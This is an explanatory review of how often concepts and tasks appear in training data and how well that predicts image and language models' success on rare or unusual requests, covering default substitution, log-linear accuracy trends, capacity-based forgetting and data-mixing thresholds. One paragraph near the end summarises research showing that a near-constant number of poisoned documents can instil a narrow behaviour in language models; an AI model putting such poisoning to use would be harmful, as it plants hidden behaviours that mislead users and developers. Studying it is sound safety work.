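# How Well Training-Data Frequency Predicts Whether AI Models Follow Unusual Requests

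## Rarity, unusual requests and what counts as prediction

Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, learn from millions or billions of captioned images, and some subjects and poses appear in those images far more often than others. When asked for an analog clock showing 6:50, these models often draw one showing 10:10 instead. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested commercial image models on three times, including 6:50, and several kept drawing 10:10 even when the prompt spelled out the time. Watch advertising has favoured 10:10 for decades, so the training photographs presumably favour it too, though Cazzaniga did not test what causes the error.

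The clock example raises a general question about how well the frequency of something in the training data predicts whether a model will produce it on request. This question applies equally to language models.

Developers train both language models and image models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge general corpus, and an image model learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. Post-training then uses further examples and reinforcement learning (rewarding some outputs over others) to make the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. A frequency count over the pretraining corpus leaves out whatever post-training adds. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this gap in *Embers of Autoregression*. They analyse only next-word prediction because they conjecture that pretraining,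 which is much longer, shapes the model more.

A few concepts in a web-sized corpus appear constantly, but most appear rarely, a pattern known as the long tail. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in every image-text collection they examined in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Requests and instructions fall in the tail too. A novel goal specification is a stated aim or rule that seldom or never appeared in that form in the training data. For example, a library might tell its assistant never to reveal how a novel ends, except to a reader who has already returned the book. Each word in that rule is ordinary, but the rule is probably new. If rarity predicted failure well, developers could work out in advance which rules a model is likely to break, including rules meant to keep it safe, but if it predicts failure only loosely, they need to test each rule.

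### Kinds of rarity and kinds of failure

"Rare" covers at least three situations. A rare concept is one that hardly appears in training, such as an obscure bird species or the director of a minor film. A rare combination has common parts that seldom appear together, such as a tuba in an aquarium. A request can also go against a default, the output a model tends to give for a subject when nothing else is specified. Requests for a clock at 6:50 or a yellow strawberry are examples. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) shows a leading image generator of the time drawing the yellow strawberry in red.

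These overlap, since photographs of clocks at 6:50 are presumably scarce as well. But the clock, unlike the tuba in an aquarium, has a single strong rival, because 10:10 can replace every other time of day. One would therefore have to count the 10:10 clocks in a dataset as well as the 6:50 clocks.

A model can also produce a wrong picture for different reasons. It may never have learned to do what the request asks, it may have the ability but still produce the default (an error called default substitution), or it may misread the instruction. A user who types "ten to seven" could get a clock at 10:07, which looks almost exactly like the default, so one picture isn't enough to tell which failure produced it.

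These failures need different remedies. If the model misread the request, rewording can help. If it lacks the ability, rewording won't help, and it needs more training or an outside source, such as a retrieved document for a forgotten fact. If it has the ability but falls back on its default, the request has to be more forceful or take another form. The output can help distinguish these cases. In some of Cazzaniga's trial images, the requested time is printed in the watch's date window while the hands stay at 10:10. The requested time evidently reached the picture, so the model probably didn't misread the digits.

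Park and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompts bring it out. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence (having a capability) and performance (using it in a given situation). They trained small image models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for the missing combination, a small blue circle. Plain prompts worked after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and failed in others. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations directly, or exaggerated the colour signal in the prompt, the model consistently produced the right picture from about 6,000 steps. In a test on photographs of faces, plain prompts for women with hats never worked reliably within two million steps, although adjusting the activations could produce them. Because the models were small and the data tidy,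 the results show that this gap between ability and behaviour can occur, but not how often it explains failures in commercial systems.

The same experiments suggest one way a default can form. People rarely caption a photograph "red strawberry", because they already expect strawberries to be red. Park and colleagues imitated this by deleting the word "red" from captions of red triangles. As they deleted it more often, the model responded to requests for a blue triangle with purple triangles and eventually red ones. The captions mentioned the colour less often while the number of red triangles stayed the same, so a simple count of images would not detect the change.

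When a fix works, it only partly shows why the model failed before. Attaching a drawing of the dial took two models in Cazzaniga's test from no correct images to nine out of nine, but left a third, Krea 2, at zero. The first two could evidently draw the hands in unusual positions, but the drawing also spared them from converting a time into angles. Retraining is no easier to interpret. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on synthetic clocks, with the hand angles supplied as numbers, raised accuracy from under 1% to between 63% and 78%. The training might have taught the model a missing skill, weakened its tendency to draw 10:10, or both.

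### An odds model of default substitution

A little arithmetic shows why a clear instruction can still lose to a default. McCoy and colleagues frame a language model's task with Bayes' rule: the best output is the one that scores highest when you multiply how well it fits the input by how common it is in general. They add that a model need not compute those two quantities separately for its behaviour to look as if it did. Applied to a contest between two outputs, the rule becomes

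odds of the requested output over the default = prior odds × strength of the instruction.

The prior odds are the odds of a 6:50 picture against a 10:10 picture when the prompt specifies no time. The instruction's strength is the factor by which the words "showing 6:50" multiply those odds. Suppose a model given no time draws 900 clocks at 10:10 for each one at 6:50, and the instruction has a strength of 300. The odds become 300/900, or 1 to 3, so the model gets the time right in only 25% of pictures. With a strength of 9,000, the odds are 10 to 1, and the model gets the time right in about 91% of pictures.

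These numbers are invented, and the model is an illustration, not a measured law. It also ignores every output other than the two in contention. But it is worth seeing what happens to it when the requested clock becomes ten times rarer:

| Strength of the instruction | Success at prior odds of 1 to 900 | Success at prior odds of 1 to 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | 3% |
| 9,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 900,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

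The same tenfold change causes a drop of 22 percentage points in the top row, 41 in the middle and less than one at the bottom. If real models behave anything like this, the effect of rarity has no single size. An effect measured on systems that follow instructions weakly could nearly vanish in systems that follow them well, even with the same training data. Training data may also affect both the prior odds and the strength, since a model learns little about what "6:50" should look like from captions that never mention the time.

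*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule in logarithmic form, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio, which corresponds to the instruction's strength. A model built on this rule predicted the held-out behaviour of small language models with a correlation of 0.98, although it fits averages of that behaviour better than the raw data.

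Factual questions offer a rough analogue in text. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the right one. The researchers could not see training counts, so they measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each item. The low end of that range is weak evidence of a bias toward popular answers, and for films the typical wrong answer from ChatGPT was less popular than the right one. The birthplace errors look far more like default substitution, because most of them were well-known cities and the same few cities recurred.

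### Slope, binned averages and single items

The question "How strongly does frequency predict success?" can mean three things, and the same study can give a large number for one and a small number for another.

Suppose 500 requests are sorted into five equal bins by how often their subjects appear in the training data, with subjects in each bin appearing ten times as often as those in the bin before. The model succeeds on 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% of the requests in successive bins. The slope is 5 percentage points of accuracy per tenfold increase in frequency. The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the five bin averages is 1.0, because the five points lie on a straight line.

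The correlation between frequency and the 500 individual outcomes, each a success or a failure, is much lower than a correlation with bin averages would suggest. The bin averages vary around the overall mean of 60% with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, while individual outcomes, scored as 0 or 100, have a standard deviation of about 49. The item-level correlation is the ratio of the two, about 0.14, so frequency accounts for about 2% of the variation. In a random pair of one successful and one failed request, the successful one has the more frequent subject about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Knowing a request's bin doesn't improve on guessing "success" every time, because at least half the requests in every bin succeed.

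The binned correlation also does not measure the slope. Bins at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would again give a correlation of 1.0, even though the slope would be four times as steep and the item-level correlation would be about 0.57.

Binned averages are still useful because they reduce noise and show the shape of a trend, which is what someone deciding how much data to collect needs. A developer who wants to know whether a particular instruction will fail needs the item-level correlation. But that correlation can be low even when frequency fully determines each request's *chance* of success. It is only 0.14 in the example above, because a single attempt at a 60% chance is close to a coin toss. Researchers have to repeat each request many times to find out whether frequency is a poor guide or the outcomes are just noisy.

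Most published figures use binned averages. Udandarao and colleagues average performance within bins of log frequency and report a correlation for each plotted line as evidence for a log-linear relation, in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time frequency is multiplied by a fixed factor. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) also averages accuracy within bins, grouping questions by the number of relevant documents in the training data (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on).

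*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) shows that scoring single items more than once is practical. It uses a set of Dutch word puzzles, each of which gives three clues to different senses of one word that the solver has to name. Every model attempts each of the 200 test puzzles six times, once for each order of the clues, and van Noord and Voors average the six results into a score for that puzzle. Correlating such scores with the frequency of each answer, item by item, would reduce the effect of luck in a single attempt.

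### Rarity and difficulty

Even a strong item-level correlation between training frequency and performance would not show that rarity causes failure, because rare items may also be harder. Obscure bird species may look more alike than familiar ones, and questions about minor figures may be more complicated than questions about famous ones. In that case, a model could do badly on rare items for reasons that more training examples would not fix.

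Kandpal and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that questions with few relevant documents are "simply harder", and they offer two replies. One is that human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This is weaker support than it seems, because the human annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the models had to answer from memory, and the articles on rarer subjects were shorter.

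Their other reply is an experiment in which they trained a language model of 4.8 billion parameters, trained it again after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, and compared the two versions on those questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that exposure to those documents helped cause the correct answers. On questions that had had few, both versions did badly and the deletion changed little. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about rare questions, which might be hard for some other reason.

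Another approach is to compare tasks that are equally complex. McCoy and colleagues use common and rare versions of the same procedure, such as decoding a message by shifting each letter back 13 places (a popular way to hide spoilers online) or back 2 places. The steps are the same, so complexity is unlikely to explain a gap in performance. McCoy and colleagues take such a gap to mean only that the rare version is harder for the model, not that the model cannot do it.

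Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, keep the question fixed and vary only how famous the wrong options are. Much like the odds model above, theirs treats the probability of each multiple-choice answer as a popularity prior times a popularity-free belief. For one model, they report a correlation of −0.89 between being correct and choosing a popular option when all the wrong options are more famous than the right one. But every error in that setup is necessarily a more popular choice, so much of the correlation comes from the construction. Accuracy is a better guide, and it changed less. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous but irrelevant names may be easy to rule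 out. If so, changing the fame of the options also changed how hard they were to eliminate, so the test did not hold difficulty constant.

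## Single concepts: counting them and the log-linear relation

To measure how rarity affects image models, Udandarao and colleagues counted how often thousands of concepts appear in five collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models trained on those collections. Ten of the models are versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text. CLIP can classify a new photograph by comparing it with the name of each possible class and picking the closest. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model has had no training for the particular test. The other 24 models are text-to-image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, whose developers released both the model and the source of its training data.

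### How the count works

Udandarao and colleagues first listed the concepts to count. They took class names such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth" from 17 classification tests. They took nouns from eight sets of image-generation prompts and from two retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the caption for an image or the image for a caption. The caption "A man is wearing a hat" gives "man" and "hat". After they dropped concepts that occurred in fewer than five test items, 4,029 remained.

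Next they searched the captions. Software reduced each word to its dictionary form (lemmatisation), so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and built an index of which captions contain each word. For a concept of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them.

The researchers also searched the images, using a tagging model called RAM++ that estimates the probability that each concept is in an image. They counted a concept as present if its probability was above 0.7, a strict cut-off they chose because they preferred missing some true examples to counting false ones. A concept's final frequency is the number of image-caption pairs in which both searches found it.

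This procedure misses some examples. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the concepts to help RAM++ with synonyms, but the caption search still requires the word itself. If the concept is "eggplant", a photograph captioned "grilled aubergine" is not counted, even when RAM++ recognises the vegetable. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) shows how large such an error can be. Verma, Rassin and colleagues found 172 training images of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that spelling, yet Stable Diffusion drew her much more recognisably than people with similar counts. They found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie".

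Captions also don't always match their images. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept shared by the caption and the image in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection. The rate was highest in a collection from the photo site Flickr, where people often describe the occasion rather than what is visible. The model still trains on these pairs, but they add nothing to the count.

The list consists of objects, scenes and some actions, with few abstract concepts. A count of clocks also doesn't distinguish those showing 10:10 from those showing 6:50, and it doesn't record which concepts appear together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP is also highly sensitive to which concepts appear together.

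Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) partly fixed some of these problems in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*. They started from a longer list of 19,261 concepts. They found that RAM++'s confidence scores could be unreliable across such a varied list, so they added a second model to locate each object in the picture. This pipeline found 12,253 of the concepts in 128 million image-text pairs.

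### What a tenfold increase buys

Udandarao and colleagues found the same log-linear pattern in every collection. The table shows the average classification accuracy of five of their CLIP models, with concepts grouped by frequency. The number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions of pairs. ViT-B-16 is a medium-sized image network, and ViT-L-14 is a larger one. The last column shows the average gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in frequency, calculated from the four groups with non-zero counts.

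| Training data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Gain per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% | 9.1 points |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% | 10.5 points |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 21% | 25% | 30% | 39% | 46% | 7.0 points |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% | 6.2 points |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60% | 59% | 62% | 68% | 77% | 5.9 points |

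The larger model correctly classifies concepts with 50 matched pairs in LAION-400M about 62% of the time. At roughly 6 points per tenfold increase in pairs, accuracy would be about 68% for a concept with 500 pairs and 74% for one with 5,000. Each further 6 points requires ten times as much data, which is why Udandarao and colleagues describe the models as needing exponentially more data for linear improvement. They base this on comparisons between different concepts, though, and did not add pictures of a single concept to measure how its accuracy changed.

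The line isn't perfectly straight either. For the larger LAION-400M model, accuracy rises by 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points over three successive tenfold increases in frequency, so the last gain is more than twice the first. Above 10,000 pairs, accuracy dips in the two smallest collections. Udandarao and colleagues suspect this is because many very common words are ambiguous ("watch", "bear") or broad ("dog").

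The counts are also of little use for comparing different models. The larger LAION-400M model gets 59% on concepts with one to ten matched pairs, while the CC-12M model gets 57% on concepts with thousands, and the LAION concepts are presumably more obscure. So a developer can't estimate the chance of success from a count of 50 without knowing a good deal about the model and the rest of its data.

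Even within one model, frequency predicts results for single images poorly, much as in the invented example of 500 requests above. For the larger LAION-400M model, the correlation is 0.98 across the four non-zero averages, but it would be only about 0.14 across single images if every group contained the same number of images. Under the same assumption, the single-image correlation for the CC-3M model would be about 0.24.

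The table's zero column shows that models trained on CC-3M do much worse on concepts with no matched pairs than on concepts with a few, while models trained on LAION-400M do about as well or slightly better. The most likely explanation is that the strict count missed many concepts that do occur in LAION-400M. Udandarao and colleagues leave zero-count concepts out of their main plots because the counts are noisy, although the general trend holds when these concepts are included.

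### Near copies, synthetic data and training method

A common concept might be easy simply because having more training images of it makes near copies of the test images more likely. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a set of 200 million LAION pairs and a version without the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million did substantially worse overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of frequency. Near copies of images from the other tests may have remained in the smaller set, because the filtering used only ImageNet.

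The other control used 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and models again did better on the more frequent concepts. This is some evidence that rare concepts don't fail only because they are harder, since a concept that is rare on the web need not be rare in the artificial set. It isn't decisive, because image generators presumably produced these pictures, and a generator that draws a rare bird badly supplies bad training examples of it however many it makes.

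The training method affects how much imbalance in the data reduces accuracy. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP with ordinary supervised classifiers, which learn to choose from a fixed list of labels. It correlates the frequency of each ImageNet class with accuracy on that class, without averaging into bins. The correlation was weaker for CLIP than for the supervised classifiers, and it weakened further as the training data grew. The table above roughly fits this, since the gain per tenfold step is smallest for LAION-400M.

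Wen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how CLIP compares images with captions. A supervised classifier chooses among all the classes at every training step, so common classes always compete with rare ones, whereas CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch. In one of their datasets, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained about 600 of the 1,000 classes, and the proportion would be far smaller for the many concepts on the open web. To test this explanation, they trained a supervised classifier to choose among a random subset of the classes at each step. Its bias toward common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More descriptive captions made CLIP even less sensitive to frequency.

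None of this contradicts the log-linear result. CLIP still does worse on rarer concepts, but how much worse depends on choices a developer can make without changing the data.

### Let It Wag! and the far end of the tail

To test the rarest concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a set of 130,000 photographs called *Let It Wag!*. It covers 290 of the least frequent concepts on their list (median count 97.5), including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They used only photographs posted after January 2023, to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand.

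All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on *Let It Wag!* than on ImageNet, by about 12 to 37 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-B-16, for example, scored 68% on ImageNet and 38% on *Let It Wag!*.

Difficulty may explain part of that gap, since the set has many birds, snakes and aircraft that closely resemble one another, while ImageNet has many easy classes. A fairer comparison would match each rare concept with a common one that has equally close lookalikes.

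Model size also strongly affects accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues tested several models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion pairs. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, scored 44% on *Let It Wag!* and 70% on ImageNet. The largest, with 2.5 billion, scored 64% and 80%. Both were trained on the same collection, so the larger model's gain of nearly 20 points on rare concepts did not come from those concepts being more common in its training data.

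### Image generators

The 2024 evidence is weaker for drawing rare things than for recognising them. The main plot for image generators uses an aesthetic score, which estimates how attractive a picture is, so a beautiful picture of the wrong bird would score well. Udandarao and colleagues also report automatic scores for how well the picture fits the prompt, and these show a similar trend. But CLIP computes those scores and is itself worse at rare concepts, so some of the trend could come from CLIP rather than the image generators.

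## Why rare tasks are learned late or not at all

The *Let It Wag!* scores suggest that a larger model learns more from the same few examples than a smaller one does. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that common tasks take up a small model's limited capacity, and that further training on them overwrites what the model learned from rare ones. They derive this in a simplified model that can be solved exactly, then test it on language models.

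### The utility ranking

The simplified model learns many tasks at once. For each task, it calculates an output from a long list of input numbers. That output depends on several features, which here are particular weighted sums of the inputs. The model first compresses the input into N numbers, where N is its width, and uses those same N numbers for every task. If the tasks together have more than N features, it has to leave some of them out.

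Huang and colleagues prove that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = task frequency × the feature's contribution to the task.

In symbols, u = πλ, where π is the share of training examples that come from the task and λ is the feature's strength, meaning how much squared error the model avoids on that task by keeping the feature. The two are multiplied because training minimises the average error over all examples, so a feature that helps on 1% of examples has the same u as one that helps a hundredth as much on all of them.

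Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1%, and its first feature has strength 1. The ranking below omits ranks 4 to 8, which all belong to the common task.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.99 × 1 | 0.9900 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.99 × 1/4 | 0.2475 |
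| 3 | Common task, third | 0.99 × 1/9 | 0.1100 |
| 9 | Common task, ninth | 0.99 × 1/81 | 0.0122 |
| 10 | Rare task, first | 0.01 × 1 | 0.0100 |
| 11 | Common task, tenth | 0.99 × 1/100 | 0.0099 |

A model with room for nine features never keeps the rare task's first feature. It captures about 94% of the common task and none of the rare one. Replacing the ninth common feature with the rare one would let the model begin learning the rare task, but it would raise the average error by 0.0022, so training doesn't converge on that solution.

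A model with room for ten features keeps the rare one. Huang and colleagues call this point the critical width, the smallest N at which the N-th most useful common feature is worth no more than the rare feature. If the rare task supplied 0.1% of the examples instead of 1%, the critical width would rise from 10 to 32, so the model would need to be about three times as wide. That ratio depends on how quickly the strengths of the common features fall off.

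The nine-feature model could learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone. It fails because of the other data in the mixture, so later training aimed at the rare task might still teach it.

Training longer on the same mixture doesn't help, because it leaves every utility unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained models of different widths on 32 tasks and found that the error on each task matched the ranking. When they extended some of the runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the models still did no better than guessing the average answer on tasks they hadn't fitted by step 100,000.

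A feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength, so frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns first. If a task makes up 2% of the data and its leading feature has a strength of 0.1, that feature's utility is 0.002. If another task makes up 0.5% and its leading feature has a strength of 1, the utility is 0.005, so the model keeps the rarer task's feature first. Huang and colleagues also ran mixtures in which some tasks needed only two features to cover 90% of their signal and others needed twelve. In those runs, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still predicted the error. If real models work this way, frequency should predict failure well among tasks of similar structure, and less well across a mixed set of requests.

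### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up, and how it gets there depends on what happens at each training step. Each step computes a gradient, which gives the small change in the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on the current batch of examples. A change that helps with one task can undo what the model learned for another, which is called gradient interference.

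Huang and colleagues illustrate how a rare task can go unlearned with one neuron and two tasks. The neuron can point toward the common task, the rare task, or somewhere in between. When it points almost entirely toward the common task, each rare example multiplies the neuron's slight tilt toward the rare task by 1 + 2η, where η is the step size, and each common example multiplies the tilt by 1 − 2η. With a step size of 0.001 and one rare example in every hundred, the rare example increases the tilt by 0.2%, and the 99 common examples that follow cut it by 18%. The neuron ends up learning only the common task. In a simulation where the rare task supplied 10% of the examples, adding a second neuron solved the problem because each neuron learned one task.

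Width also helps because of how training updates shrink as error falls. A task changes the model only through the error that remains on it, so common tasks cause only small updates once the model has learned them well. In the simplified model, the upper limit on the size of these updates is proportional to the square root of the remaining error. A wide model can reduce its error on common tasks to almost nothing, after which their updates have little effect on the rare task's features.

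To separate the effects of retention and frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a set number of steps, then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch. For a task that makes up 0.06% of the data, a gap of 1,280 steps at 512 examples per step means a batch with about 390 rare examples. The total number of rare examples stays the same however long the gap is. Narrow models learned a little of the rare task from each of these batches and lost it before the next one, while wide models retained enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt learning of the rare task at every width, but far more in the narrow models. The frequent tasks were largely unaffected. So how much a narrow model learns from the same number of examples can depend on their spacing, which a frequency count doesn't record.

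In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a very small language model (11.5 million parameters) on web pages. It learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and by step 925 it was right on 94% of such prompts with names it had not trained on. By step 3,500 it was right on almost none of them, even though the training data still included text supporting the rule. The model had switched to "he", the more common pronoun in the corpus, much as image models default to 10:10 when drawing clocks. It still continued "Tom cried because" correctly. In Pythia, a family of public language models of different sizes, the smallest models lost the rule most completely, and the loss no longer occurred at 410 million parameters.

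Li and Sreedhar also edited a corpus of simple stories so that "a" replaced "an" before vowels in a chosen fraction of cases. With about 23 correct examples for each incorrect one, the model chose "an" correctly 96% of the time. This fell to 67% when the two were nearly equal, 49% with about one correct example for every two incorrect ones, and zero when no correct examples remained. In the reverse experiment, they added support for the "she" rule back into the web corpus, but the behaviour did not return, even at up to three times the density that had sustained it in the stories. This is a problem for the utility account, in which restoring a task's frequency should restore its place in the ranking.

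Capacity also matters in later training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that models trained close to saturation could not learn new information without overwriting old knowledge. When a model had spare capacity, mixing in text it had generated nearly eliminated the forgetting.

### Setting the frequency by design

Because a simplified model with separate tasks is very different from a language model, Huang and colleagues trained language models from scratch using OLMo, an openly published model design, and Dolma, a public corpus. The models had from 4 million to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers supplemented the training text with tasks that were unlikely to exist anywhere else.

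Huang and colleagues picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens precede a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. The training text might contain "address analyze pony", where "pony" means yes and another arbitrary word means no. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, wrapping round at 100, so 70 and 45 give 15. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. They trained the models on half of these pairs and tested them on the rest, which a model can't answer from memory alone.

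The insertion rate ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full run of some 50,000 batches included about 5,000 examples, or roughly one for each training pair.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they answered both training pairs and unseen pairs correctly. On the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies made the late jump, called grokking, from memorising examples to following the general rule. Within a run, models learned in order of frequency on the comparison task and on two arithmetic tasks already present in Dolma.

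Whether rarity delayed learning or prevented it depended on how often the task appeared in training. At roughly 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of every size had about the same error on the task once they had reached the same general skill at predicting text, which the larger models reached sooner. At one example per batch (about one in every four million tokens), the smaller models' error on the task levelled off, one model after another, while the larger models kept improving.

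Spacing had an effect here too. Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency the same and compared one example in every batch with 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher error on the task.

A model that had learned the comparison task represented the hidden order of the tokens along a single direction in its activations. Swapping the value along that direction for one from another example changed the answer as predicted 96% of the time. Larger models and models trained on more frequent examples of the task developed this representation sooner.

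The direct evidence for interference is less clear. On the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text matched the task's gradient, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the one-billion-parameter model. They interpret the higher average as a sign of random collisions between ordinary text and the task. But unless they averaged absolute values, a positive average means that ordinary text was pushing these neurons in the direction the task needed. The small model's large variation from batch to batch is better evidence of interference than its average.

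The main strength of the OLMo experiment is that the researchers chose how often each task appeared. Two runs could differ only in the frequency of the same arbitrary task, so the rarer version was not harder, more ambiguous or worse labelled. A correlation across a web corpus can't exclude those explanations, because nobody controlled how often a subject such as wormsnakes appears in it. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment also changed exposure directly, but it was least informative about rare questions, while the OLMo models differ most on rare tasks. The OLMo results therefore support the claim that, for these tasks, lowering the frequency was enough to cause the smaller models to fail.

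More examples are not always better. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and replaced a fixed fraction of the sequences with examples of one grammatical task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Without these examples, the model preferred the right name on only 28% of prompts with new names, meaning names that didn't appear in the examples. It reached about 90% when examples made up 5% or 15% of the sequences, but 76% when they made up 30%. At all three rates, it was perfect on names from the examples. The examples came from a fixed pool of 4,000, so the model trained on each one about 96 times at the 30% rate, compared with 16 times at 5%. That repetition may have encouraged it to learn the particular names instead of the rule.

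### Share of the data or number of examples

Every OLMo model was trained on the same batches, so a task's share of the data and its absolute count rose together. If the rest of the corpus grows, the share falls but the count stays the same. The utility ranking depends only on share, so enlarging the corpus in the same proportions would not help a model learn a rare task.

The best evidence for this comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025), which mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share passed about 30%. The same kind of threshold appeared when the inserted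 examples were calculations of the slope between two points.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a packing problem, in which limited capacity goes to whatever reduces overall error most per unit of space. This is close to the utility argument. It also implies, oddly, that discarding some of the biographies can improve accuracy, because each remaining one gets a larger share if their total share is fixed. Gu and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Restating facts very compactly also helped, since each fact then appeared more often in the same amount of text.

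They also found that the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each, so that the number of copies stayed fixed while their share of the data changed. Models with eight billion parameters memorised text with the same number of copies less well when the corpus was larger. Smaller models did not remember text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and they remembered more when it all appeared in the last quarter. If later updates overwrite what a model learned earlier, that would explain the effects of both corpus size and timing.

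*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a near-constant number of documents can instil a narrow behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whatever share of the data those documents make up. This seems to conflict with the utility account, but the two may be compatible. A narrow behaviour may need very few features, and if ordinary text hardly uses those features, common updates will seldom overwrite them. Model size may also offset the smaller share. A model with 13 billion parameters is about 22 times larger than one with 600 million, so if its training data grows in proportion, a fixed number of documents becomes a share 22 times smaller. By Gu and colleagues' power law, the minimum frequency would fall about 35-fold over the same range, so the documents would still exceed it. This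 is a rough extrapolation, since the power law comes from biographies, which are quite different from poison documents.

The number of examples of a behaviour and their share of the training data probably both matter. A model needs some minimum number of examples to learn the behaviour at all, while share has more to do with whether the model retains it through the rest of training. To predict the outcome, a developer who knew only the count or only the share would still need to know the model's size and have some idea of how much else competes for the same features.

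### How far the account reaches

The sharp cut-off in the worked example depends on the simplified model being linear, with each feature taking up one of N slots. Real networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that four families of open language models appear to work this way. In the paper's own simplified model, a network with strong superposition represented all the features, but they interfered with each other, and the less frequent ones tended to overlap more. A rare feature would then be noisy instead of absent, and would improve gradually as the network got wider. Even with sharp cut-offs, though, an average over thousands of concepts with different thresholds could look like the smooth log-linear relation found for CLIP.

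The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest language model Huang and colleagues tested was an OLMo model with 4 billion parameters, and they tested none trained well beyond the usual amount of data. A task that is too rare for a 20-million-parameter model to learn may be common enough for a current commercial model. However, larger models sometimes do worse when an unusual request contradicts a trained habit.

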